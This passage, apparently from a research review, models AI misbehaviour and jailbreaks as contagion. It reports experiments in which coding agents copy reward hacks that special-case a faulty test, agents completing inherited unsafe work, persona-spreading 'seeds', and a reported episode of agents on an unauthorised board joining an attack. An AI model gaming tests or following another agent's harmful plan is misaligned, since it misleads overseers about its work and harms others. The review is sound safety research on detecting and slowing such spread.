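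*β*₁ × (share of models contaminated) × *S*₁ − (*γ*₁ + *μ*₁) *I*₁.

Here

- *S*₁ is the number of clean corpora;
- *β*₁ is the rate at which contaminated models contaminate them;
- *γ*₁ is the rate at which people filter contaminated corpora;
- *μ*₁ is the rate at which corpora fall out of use.

The equation for models has the same form, with *β*₂ for contamination by corpora, *γ*₂ for retraining and *μ*₂ for retirement. Contamination can sustain itself only if

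*R*₀ = √[*β*₁*β*₂ / ((*γ*₁ + *μ*₁)(*γ*₂ + *μ*₂))]

is greater than 1.

Wang's baseline numbers illustrate how the formula is derived, assuming for simplicity that there are as many models as corpora. All rates are per month. A model stays contaminated for 1/(0.06 + 0.03), or about 11 months, and contaminates 0.216 corpora a month, or about 2.4 in total. Each of those corpora stays contaminated for 1/(0.099 + 0.02), or about 8.4 months, and contaminates 0.34 models a month, or about 2.9 in total. One contaminated model therefore leads to about 6.9 others after a full loop. Each loop has two steps, so the average growth per step is the square root of 6.9, or about 2.6.

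The two contamination rates are multiplied together, so an intervention in either layer can stop the loop. Better filtering of text would also protect models. But with the other numbers unchanged, people would have to filter contaminated text eight times as fast, raising *γ*₁ from about 0.1 to 0.8, to bring *R*₀ down to 1.

All of these values are guesses to some degree. Wang calculates *γ*₁ by multiplying the accuracy of AI-text detectors (about 85%) by the share of platforms that use them (about 12%), and treats the product as a monthly rate. *R*₀ ranges from 1.1 in the most optimistic scenario to 6.6 in the most pessimistic, and Wang presents these values as illustrations, not measurements.

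The equations also assume that every model draws on every corpus about equally. In simulations of a dense network of corpora and models, the equations explained about 97% of the variation in contamination. When a fifth of the models had ten times as much traffic as the rest, the figure fell to 29%. A few companies produce much of the world's AI text, so real traffic may be closer to the uneven case, where the equations did poorly.

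Wang also ran experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The first model in each chain trained on real encyclopedia text. Each later model trained on a mixture of fresh real text and the previous model's output, for seven rounds. The table shows each chain's final perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text (lower is better). All the chains started at 33.5.

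| Synthetic share of training text | Perplexity after seven rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

More synthetic text did more damage, and the damage was severe only when no real text remained. A shorter set of runs on Shakespeare showed a similar pattern. But any model of repeated training would predict this pattern, so it is only weak evidence for the epidemic version. The experiments did not measure how many corpora or models were contaminated, and they found no sharp threshold.

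A further 1,088 runs tested the prediction that, in an ecosystem of many models, text from several models does less harm than the same amount from one. When all the text was synthetic, perplexity rose by 85.6 with five models and by 87.6 with one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When half the text was synthetic, the difference disappeared.

The loop is a useful way to organise the question of unsafe behaviour, but the experiments provide no direct evidence about it. Model collapse makes text worse and less varied. A jailbreak technique or a harmful disposition might need only a few documents, as in the poisoning experiment, or might vanish among the rest of the data. The values of *β* and *γ* for either could be completely different.

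### Personas that users carry between models

Some users try to move a chatbot's personality from one model to another. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, describes users who post on behalf of chatbot personas that talk about spirals, awakening and their own consciousness. Some of the posts contain "seeds", texts meant to bring out a similar persona in a new chat or in a different company's model. Lopez found most of the early cases among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

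If this works as described, a model helps write the text, a user posts it, another user copies it, and a second model acts on it. A seed would then spread much like a jailbreak prompt, except that an AI model would be one of its authors. Posts could also enter training data later, without further help from users.

The evidence is weak because it consists mainly of public posts that one person collected and interpreted. People who post about an unusual persona are unlikely to be typical users, and a reader can't tell how much of a post the user wrote. The personas may also resemble each other without any transfer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that two copies of its Claude model, left to talk to each other, often drifted towards spiritual themes and expressions of gratitude. If models share such tendencies, thousands of users could encounter similar personas independently.

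A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give new chats either a seed or an equally long mystical text that no persona had written, then have people rate the replies without knowing which text each chat had received. If both texts produced the same persona, its character would come from the model and the general subject, with very little coming from the seed.

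## Do AI agents pick up unsafe behaviour from one another as people do?

AI agents copy rule-breaking from one another, and many do so after seeing it only once. In that respect, rule-breaking spreads more like gossip, which people can pass on after hearing it once, than like a strike, which people tend to join only after several others have. But how much agents copy varies greatly with the model and the task, and there is little evidence so far that the copying can sustain itself.

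The earliest work studied messages that an attacker had designed so that agents would pass them on. *Prompt Infection* (2024) described prompts that copied themselves from one agent to the next, and the altered image in the *Agent Smith* simulation spread in a similar way. Newer experiments test whether agents also pick up bad behaviour from a teammate's ordinary work.

### A test that honest code fails

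The largest of these studies is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Vaid wrote down each experiment's design and predictions before running it. The experiments were about reward hacking, which means earning a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking instead of doing the task.

Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. For example, if the problem were to add two numbers, the faulty test might expect 2 and 3 to make 6. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent could break the instructions by writing code that returned 6 whenever it received 2 and 3.

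Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because honest code always failed one test, only code that cheated could be labelled "accepted".

About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it. So some agents start cheating independently, just as two people can come up with the same jailbreak.

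### One cheat was usually enough

Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In most of the later experiments, Vaid planted the cheat and decided which agents would see it. The effect remained large, and homophily can't explain it, because the agents didn't choose what they saw.

One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents for each number:

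| Model | No cheat in view | One | Three | Prediction for three if exposures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | over 99% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The predictions treat each cheat as a separate chance to persuade the agent, as the independent-cascade model does with neighbours. For gpt-5.6-terra, 83% of agents stayed honest with no cheat in view and 42% with one, so a single cheat failed to persuade about half of the agents that would otherwise have been honest (0.42/0.83 ≈ 0.51). Three cheats should leave

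0.83 × 0.51³ ≈ 0.11,

or 11% honest and 89% cheating. In fact only 68% cheated. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of that size, though 78 agents are too few to rule it out. A strict threshold of two fits even worse, because the first cheat should then have had no effect, and it had by far the largest.

The shortfall suggests that the cheats an agent saw did not each have an independent chance of influencing it. One cheat already shows an agent that the trick works and that the system accepts it, so two more examples add little information. Similarly, the first view of a Facebook post had the most effect on whether people reshared it.

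Alternatively, some agents may resist however many cheats they see. Suppose 30% of the gpt-5.6-terra agents would never cheat. The other 70% would then cheat 24% of the time after seeing no cheats and 83% of the time after seeing one. If each exposure acted independently, seeing three would raise their rate to 99%, or 69% of all the agents, which is very close to the observed figure. This is weak support for the explanation because the 30% was chosen to fit the result. The agents were also copies of one model, so any resistance probably came from the particular programming problems rather than differences in character. On either explanation, surrounding an agent with cheats would increase its cheating much less than the simple formula predicts.

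Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and never copied it, reporting the faulty test every time. This result is still compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. If half the agents in a mixed team ran on a model like this, the cheat's reproduction number would fall by roughly half.

This result isn't a sound basis for ranking the companies, because a model that looks immune in one experiment may not be immune in another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite order. They trained models to cheat by interfering with the testing software, then showed the resulting code to other models as a teammate's past work. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, cheated in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5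 cheated in less than 1%, but it did so on up to 25% of the tasks it had failed and could retry.

### Rejected cheats and honest warnings

Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected or had no label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even when the cheat was labelled rejected from the start, most agents copied it.

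Replacing the automatic labels with an AI reviewer reduced cheating further but did not stop it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The agent may take an accepted cheat as permission, just as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The cheat may also show the agent how to cheat, since it includes working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second, so both probably contribute.

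Seeing a method of cheating may influence agents more than a comparison with peer pressure would suggest. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Most of the copying therefore didn't depend on another agent's example. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and a teammate's code is one of several sources of those patterns.

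In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so two agents could share the idea without having a line in common. This kind of spread would be hard to trace from the text alone, which is how Shen and colleagues traced families of jailbreak prompts.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they arrived before the system had accepted the cheat. In teams of six where one member had cheated and nothing was labelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. In another experiment, 20% of agents still cheated after the same warning when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. A warning also made almost no difference when it was a note in the record, above an honest agent's code.

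Agents could carry the habit of cheating to a new task, but mainly within one conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. An operator can start an agent afresh between tasks, but people can't choose to forget what their colleagues did.

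### Networks of 256 agents

A team with one shared record resembles Granovetter's crowd, where everyone sees everyone else. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw only the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated every round and 64 planted agents submitted correct code, leaving 191 agents free to change their behaviour.

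On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose every round when the honest agents stayed silent, from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

The contrast between 44% and 2% probably overstates the influence of neighbours. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents, yet 11% of agents cheated in the first round after it did. So at least 8% must have cheated without having seen a neighbour do it. The overall figure of 2% may be so low because it also covers a second programming problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated. Pooling the two problems would mislead in the same way as pooling data from two different forums, because agents with cheating neighbours would mostly be those working on the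 problem where cheating was common for other reasons.

One of those reasons may be frustration, or whatever corresponds to it in a language model. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' honest code fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. The planted cheater was therefore only one of many sources of cheating. Cheating grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds, or about 40% a round, but this doesn't mean the reproduction number was 1.4, because new cheating could start independently in every round.

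There was no outbreak on the second problem, which suggests that the same arrangement of agents can produce a large outbreak on one problem and none on another. The result doesn't test whether agents carry a habit from one task to the next, because the counts imply that four of the 12 networks worked on the second problem and the other eight on the first. A map of who was connected to whom could not have predicted the difference between the two problems. Human crowds contain people with very different thresholds, but copies of one model working on the same problem are likely to respond alike. A few trials with a single agent might therefore be more useful for forecasting than a detailed map of the network.

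Vaid also compared clustered and random networks, as Centola had done with people. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, a difference in the direction that simple contagion predicts. Among Centola's participants, behaviour spread further in the clustered networks, as complex contagion predicts.

The result is consistent with the finding that one cheat is usually enough, but it adds little support because the design had little power to detect a difference. Judging by the number of agents, each average probably comes from only two networks. Many agents also started cheating independently, which would have made any effect of network shape harder to detect. If 11% of the free agents cheat and are scattered at random, about 40% of agents already have a cheating neighbour, so long ties are less necessary for reaching the rest.

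### Beliefs and posts follow other rules

AI agents sometimes need to hear a claim from several peers before they accept it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) studied whether small language models accept a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston after hearing how many of ten peers believe it. For a plausible temperature, the model typically needed three endorsements from experts or about nine from unreliable peers. In simulated groups of 30 agents, claims that were neither very easy nor very hard to believe reached 67% of agents on average in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Centola found that clustering had the same effect in people.

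When Banerjee and Moghaddas told agents to be credulous, a single peer was enough to make them accept the claim, while agents told to be highly sceptical never accepted it. The same model can therefore follow simple contagion, complex contagion or neither, depending on its instructions.

The gap between beliefs and cheats may exist because agents can test a cheat directly. Vaid's agents could run the tests and see that a cheat passed, whereas an agent has no way to check tomorrow's weather and must rely on its peers. Similarly, a reader can try a jailbreak at once but can't test a rumour that way. This explanation is only a guess, since the two studies also used very different models and no experiment has varied only whether agents can run such tests.

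Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that neither the number nor the proportion of followed accounts that have shared a social media post is enough to predict whether an agent will share it. They told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. When 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, the chance was at most 1%. When 20 out of 100 had, which is the same proportion, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

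The content mattered most for agents that followed few accounts. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post in favour of gun ownership, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for three other posts. On a sparse network, only the gun post could spread widely from a small start, reaching 73% of agents when 1.6% had shared it initially. Watts's condition predicts this when one sharing account is often enough to make an agent share.

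Agents suit cascade models better than people do in one respect, because their adoption rules are easier to measure. Researchers usually have to guess a person's rule from incomplete records, but Baumann and Starnini measured a model's by asking it the same question 200 times. With these measurements, standard theory predicted the size of cascades among 1,000 agents and the point at which they tipped. The predictions were wrong when they left out how many accounts each agent followed. We should expect good predictions in this setting, since the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the counts. An agent with weeks of saved files and conversations would be much harder to measure.

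### When copying sustains itself

Hu and colleagues used chains of agents to test whether a cheat keeps spreading after its source has gone. Only the first agent in each chain had been trained to cheat. Each later agent saw several pieces of code from the agent before it, all of which had passed the flawed tests, and then wrote its own.

They derived a reproduction number for cheats that are still rare:

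*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Here

- *k* is the number of examples each agent sees;
- *θ* is the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them;
- *u* is the chance that its code passes without cheating when it has seen no cheats.

If a small share *x* of the examples are cheats, an agent has a chance of about *kx* of seeing one, so about *kxθ* of all attempts are new cheats. Only passing code goes to the next agent, and most of it is honest while cheats are rare. The share of cheats in the next set of examples is therefore about *kxθ*/*u*, which is *R* times the old share.

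Suppose agents see five examples and *θ* is 0.1. On easy tasks, where 80% of attempts pass honestly, *R* is about 0.6 and the cheat dies out. On hard tasks, where only 25% pass honestly, *R* is 2, so the cheat spreads. Honest successes slow the spread by diluting the cheats, even if nobody objects to cheating.

*R* exceeded 1 in only one case, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on tasks that it found hard and the cheating code included comments justifying the cheat. There, *R* was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34), and the cheat spread further along the chains. *R* was below 1 for the same model on the hard tasks without such comments, for the same model on the full set of tasks, and for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash on either set. In those cases, the cheat declined along the chains.

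Hu and colleagues then added honest solutions to the pool of examples given to agents. The formula predicted that cheating would stop growing when these solutions made up about 53% of the pool, measured before any code that failed the tests was removed. Cheating grew when no honest solutions were added, persisted when they made up 36% of the pool, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is a much stricter test than any applied to cascade models of jailbreak prompts.

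As the cheats spread over six steps, the comments justifying them also became more common and more persuasive, although nobody had asked the agents to improve them. This resembles users refining a jailbreak prompt on a forum. However, the chains began with a model trained to cheat, and the high value of *R* comes from a single model on tasks chosen for their difficulty.

### Ideas that fade as they spread

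Changes along the way can also weaken the content. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used automated trial and error to create ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. In one setting, agents met in pairs and, after each meeting, remembered only what they had written in their files. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability *p*, the idea can keep spreading when every agent meets more than 1/*p* others, for example more than five if *p* is 0.2.

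Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over people, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. On Twitter, by contrast, false stories spread further than true ones. Three of the six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did not adopt the idea of AI supremacy. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, whereas Vaid's warnings often failed once agents had accepted a cheat. Timing may explain the difference, since the short warning came before the agents encountered the idea.

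Many ideas lost their original meaning along the chain. A call for AI rights became a general custom of treating the next agent well, and a message about American dominance turned into remarks about the type of computer the agents ran on. These altered versions spread as easily as the originals. Counting the agents that carry some version of an idea would therefore overstate the harm, as it could have in *Agent Smith*.

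Less evidence comes from agents outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. When a discussion included hostile posts early, later replies contained more conflict, as often happens with people. But agents rarely let a quarrel escalate and tended to stop replying instead. The study didn't assign hostile posts at random, so a divisive topic could have caused both the early hostility and the later conflict.

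### Rare beginnings and willing followers

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent (2026) propose a three-part epidemic account of how a group of agents might go wrong. In accidental mutation, an agent starts to break the rules without having seen another do so. In contagion, other agents receive its plan and follow it. In recovery, an affected agent corrects itself, though in the equations an operator who isolates or resets it has the same effect.

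Mutation can be rare and still be almost certain to happen somewhere. If each decision has a one-in-100,000 chance of going wrong, independently of the others, 200,000 decisions have an 86% chance of producing at least one such case. Whether it spreads depends on a reproduction number, which in the simplest version is

*R* = *dq*,

where *d* is the number of other sessions that an affected agent passes its work to before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that each of them adopts the unsafe plan.

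Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios, such as approving a software release or handling medical information, to estimate how readily agents follow such a plan. A modified model with weakened safeguards wrote the beginning of an unsafe piece of work. The tested agent received this as the work done so far, with an instruction to continue.

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct harmful request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
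|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that almost never did harm on normal tasks often did harm after inheriting unsafe work. Three of the four agents were also much more likely to complete a harmful task that seemed already under way than to accept the same task as a direct request. A vendor that tests only direct requests could therefore underestimate how readily its agents would follow another agent's plan.

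These rates don't show that an outbreak would sustain itself. The experiment covered only the step from a prepared text to one agent, and did not measure whether that agent would pass the plan to others. The harm rates are at best a rough guide to *q*, and nobody measured *d*. If *q* were 40% and each affected agent passed its work to two others, *R* would be 0.8 and the outbreak would die out. If *q* were 95%, *R* would be 1.9 and the outbreak would grow. But if each agent passed its work to only one other, *R* would be 0.95 even at the higher rate, and the outbreak would still die out.

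The material may also have been unusually persuasive, because it appeared as the agent's own unfinished work and not as a message from a stranger. The low rates on normal tasks are also imprecise, because each model tried the 20 scenarios only once, and zero harmful results out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. Wu and colleagues say they have neither measured how often agents go wrong unprompted nor demonstrated a cascade.

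### Agents that were already inclined to cheat

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an independent investigation that Wu and colleagues cite. If all the attackers used the board, about 500 other agents used it without joining the attack.

At least one agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, which is some evidence of contagion. But Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have gathered agents that were misbehaving anyway and given them an excuse. Anderson adds that this could also explain why there is no evidence of any agent trying to report the others.

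This selection can be strong. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents are inclined to cheat, and half of those find a hidden board, compared with 1% of the other 900. The board then has 59 members, and 50 of them (85%) were inclined to cheat before they read it. An investigator who compared members with non-members would find the members far more inclined to cheat, even if the board had influenced nobody. The same problem arises in studying people who join a jailbreaking forum.

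Vaid's experiments avoid the problem by controlling what each agent sees, so they are good evidence that contagion among agents is possible, but they can't show how much of it happened in July. Selection and contagion may also have worked together, if the agents most likely to cheat were the first to come to the board and then learned methods there that they would not have found alone. Anderson notes that agents did use techniques that others had posted. To separate the two effects, investigators would need to know what each agent was doing before it first opened the board, and how similar agents that never found the board behaved.

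## Which measures against misinformation would also slow jailbreaks?

Deleting posts could slow the spread of jailbreaks, especially on pages that people visit for months, where a deadline for removing them that is far too slow for news would still help. Banning accounts and forums probably achieves less than it does against misinformation, and warning readers could backfire. People can also report a jailbreak privately to the vendor, who can then disable it, a measure with no close counterpart for rumours.

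### Deleting posts

Most social media posts attract attention only briefly. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and found that posts received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, and these removals disrupted less than 1% of predicted engagement.

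Yet a 24-hour deadline for deleting harmful posts can be worthwhile even on a platform as fast as X, according to a 2023 study by Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, described in UTS's *Government regulation can effectively curb social media dangers*. The study models harmful posts as self-exciting, meaning that each post prompts others for a while, and those prompt more in turn. The researchers explain on an LSE blog that the benefit of deleting a post depends on its potential harm and its half-life. Potential harm is the number of further harmful posts it generates, much like the reproduction number *R*. The half-life is the time it takes to generate half of them.

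In a simple version of the model, a post's influence fades at a constant rate. If *h* is the half-life and moderators delete the post after time *t*, its reproduction number becomes

*R*(1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)).

The table shows the share of further posts that deletion prevents. The first row uses a half-life of nine hours, which follows from the Facebook figure of 90% in 30 hours if engagement fades in this way.

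| Half-life | Deleted after 1 day | Deleted after 7 days | Deleted after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1 day | 50% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 30 days | 98% | 85% | 50% |

The 16% reduction compounds if moderators also delete every later post after a day. With an *R* of 0.95, one post leads on average to 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 others, counting all generations. Cutting *R* by 16%, to 0.8, lowers that total to 4. When *R* is 0.5, the same deadline lowers the total from 1 to about 0.7. Deletion therefore helps most with content that is close to sustaining itself.

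This is a calculation, not a trial. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) notes that experimenting with illegal content would be unethical. It also warns that platforms often delete such content only after it has circulated widely.

### Which half-life applies to a prompt?

A jailbreak prompt works until a vendor patches it, which can take weeks or months. Even the smaller prompt families that Shen and colleagues found lasted 42 days on average. If a prompt has a half-life of about 30 days, moderators who take a week to delete it would still prevent 85% of its spread.

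But by the time moderators delete a post, readers may have saved the prompt. Suppose a prompt appears in a busy forum where a post has a half-life of nine hours. After a day, about 84% of the people who would ever read it have done so. Anyone who saved the prompt can use or repost it for as long as it works, so the first row of the table is a better guide than the last.

The last row applies to prompts in a collection, such as a ranked website, a GitHub repository or a post pinned to the top of a forum. Collections keep attracting new readers for months, and one deletion can remove dozens of prompts along with the votes that recommended them. A platform with few moderators would probably achieve more by checking its collections every week than by trying to catch every new post within an hour. It would still have to recognise reworded versions, and it couldn't reach collections on other sites.

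Legal deadlines for removing content are unlikely to make platforms remove jailbreak prompts faster. Germany and Austria, for example, required platforms to remove "obviously illegal" content within 24 hours, and the EU's Digital Services Act now requires them to act "expeditiously" against illegal content. But a jailbreak prompt often breaks no law by itself, so its removal would depend on the platform's own rules.

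Goldstein and colleagues suggest investigating ways to slow the spread of posts instead of deleting them, but this seems less promising for jailbreaks. An enforced wait of an hour would greatly slow Facebook reshares, which can pass from one person to the next in seconds, but it would make no practical difference if a prompt takes ten days to pass from one forum to another.

### Banning accounts

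The best-known evidence that bans work comes from Twitter, which responded to the Capitol attack by suddenly removing 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) studied a panel of more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards.

Their method included comparing people who had followed the removed accounts with people who hadn't, before 6 January and after 12 January. Suppose, with invented numbers, that followers went from sharing ten false links a week to five, while non-followers went from four to three. The non-followers' drop suggests that followers would have shared about one fewer link even without the bans, so the remaining drop of four would be attributed to the bans.

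That reasoning holds only if, without the removals, the events of that week would have affected both groups alike. But people who followed the removed accounts could have reacted differently to the riot, or to Twitter's suspension of Donald Trump two days later. The direction of the result is more convincing than any estimate of its size would be.

Twitter's bans had a good chance of working because a few accounts did so much of the sharing. Jailbreak sharing is less concentrated. Banning the 28 most persistent accounts that Shen and colleagues found would have prevented less than a fifth of the prompts, assuming nobody replaced them. Banning the accounts that posted only once would have come too late, because each had already posted its only prompt.

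Bans could still matter in particular places, such as the Discord server where three accounts posted every jailbreak. An account that maintains a popular jailbreak collection may also influence far more people than its post count suggests. The number of accounts is therefore a poor basis for deciding whom to ban.

### Reddit's ban on its jailbreak forum

Reddit went further in December 2025 and banned an entire forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported the ban on 18 December and said the forum had more than 229,000 members. WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* gives a figure of over 200,000.

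Both reports say the official reason for the ban was a breach of Reddit's Rule 8, "don't break the site". It is less clear what the forum had done to breach it. WIRED had alerted Reddit to a request there for a sexualised image of a woman, and to the AI-made picture that another user supplied. Reddit removed both, and a spokesperson said that its rules prohibit intimate images made without consent. That statement was about the posts and doesn't establish that the images led to the ban. A rule against interfering with the site would also be an odd one to cite for them. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that some prompts threatened Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies, but offers no evidence for it.

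It is also unclear where the members went. PiunikaWeb says that Discord servers were filling up with former members and that some people were moving prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gives no numbers and names no servers. The 2026 map by Open Measures fits that account, since it places the development of jailbreaks on Discord and doesn't mention Reddit. The map would also fit if most members had lost interest and the remaining enthusiasts had been on Discord all along.

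Studies of misinformation don't settle how much such a move matters. Tech Policy Press describes earlier findings on bans as contradictory, though some suggest that a ban can reduce harm even when people move to other platforms. This may be because newcomers have more trouble finding the new site. The same should hold for jailbreaks, since someone who is only curious might come across a Reddit forum but would need an invitation to a Discord server.

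Banning a public forum where people share jailbreaks has a disadvantage, because vendors can also read the forum and find prompts to patch. Suppose 100,000 people use a prompt for four weeks before the vendor finds and patches it, for a total of 400,000 user-weeks. If a ban leaves only 30,000 of them, now on a private server, and the vendor takes 12 weeks to find the prompt, the total is 360,000. The ban removes 70% of the users but reduces use by only 10%. These numbers are invented, and the ban would reduce use much more if the vendor had other ways to detect the prompt, such as its own records of what users type. No vendor can disable a false story, so platforms lose less by driving it out of public view.

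X has instead changed its terms of service. PiunikaWeb reports that, from 15 January 2026, X's terms forbid jailbreaking and similar attempts to override safety controls, and that users who break this rule can lose their accounts. People still discuss jailbreaks on X. In June, the prominent jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 there. The rule may be aimed at people who attack X's own chatbot, Grok, rather than at those who discuss jailbreaks of other companies' models.

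### Warnings, notes and inoculation

Warning labels mark posts as possibly false, and Community Notes explain what is wrong with them. Inoculation shows people weakened examples of misleading techniques in advance so that they recognise the real ones later. These measures rely on readers not wanting to be misled.

Someone looking for a jailbreak has no such reason to heed a warning. They want a prompt that makes a chatbot answer dangerous questions, and a warning label helps them identify one. In the running example, where a post reaches 200 people and 5% of them try the prompt, *R* is 1.2. If the label puts off some readers but attracts more, so that 8% try the prompt, *R* rises to 1.9.

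Evidence on whether this happens is indirect. The rise in posts on a 4chan deepfake board after the Take It Down Act suggests that official disapproval can draw attention to a product, but the evidence is weak and concerns a law rather than a label. The experiment with harmless prompts described earlier could test the idea directly if some randomly chosen readers also saw a warning.

A note saying that a prompt has stopped working might discourage jailbreak users from trying it, because even people who don't mind breaking a vendor's rules don't want to waste their time. If the note reduced the share who try the prompt from 5% to 2%, *R* would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5. The note would have to be true, because readers can check it in seconds and would ignore the next one if it were wrong.

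Anthropic's answer to Pliny resembled a note of this kind. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It also said that getting past the model's refusals does not disable its separate filters. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have measured whether the reply made people less likely to try Pliny's methods.

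Notes remain useful for unsafe outputs that deceive people, such as a fake photograph of a disaster, but they do little about sexualised images, which cause harm even if nobody believes they are real.

Inoculation does have a counterpart for jailbreaks, but it applies to the AI model, because the jailbreak misleads the model and not the reader. A vendor can train a model or filter on examples of an attack so that it recognises new versions. AI Frontiers reports that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples. Known jailbreaks are therefore useful to vendors if someone reports them.

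### Reporting a jailbreak to the vendor first

The security community has long used coordinated disclosure for software flaws. A researcher tells the company privately, usually allows up to a few months for a fix, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of flaws that affect several companies at once.

The first person to find a jailbreak can sometimes prevent a cascade by telling the vendor before telling anyone else, because the vendor can then act while only one person knows about it.

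The main reason to keep a jailbreak private is that publishing it gives attackers a method that works until developers patch it. Software flaws have drawn far more attacks after becoming public, and AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks.

The case for publishing is strongest when developers don't act on private reports, because a public post is harder to ignore. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. Barton-Cooper's co-author, Adam Gleave, leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious a finding is and set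 their own timetable for fixing it.

Confidentiality agreements add to the pressure to publish. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons may not reveal their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's programme has comparable terms. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, it isn't clear whether a participant may warn that company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

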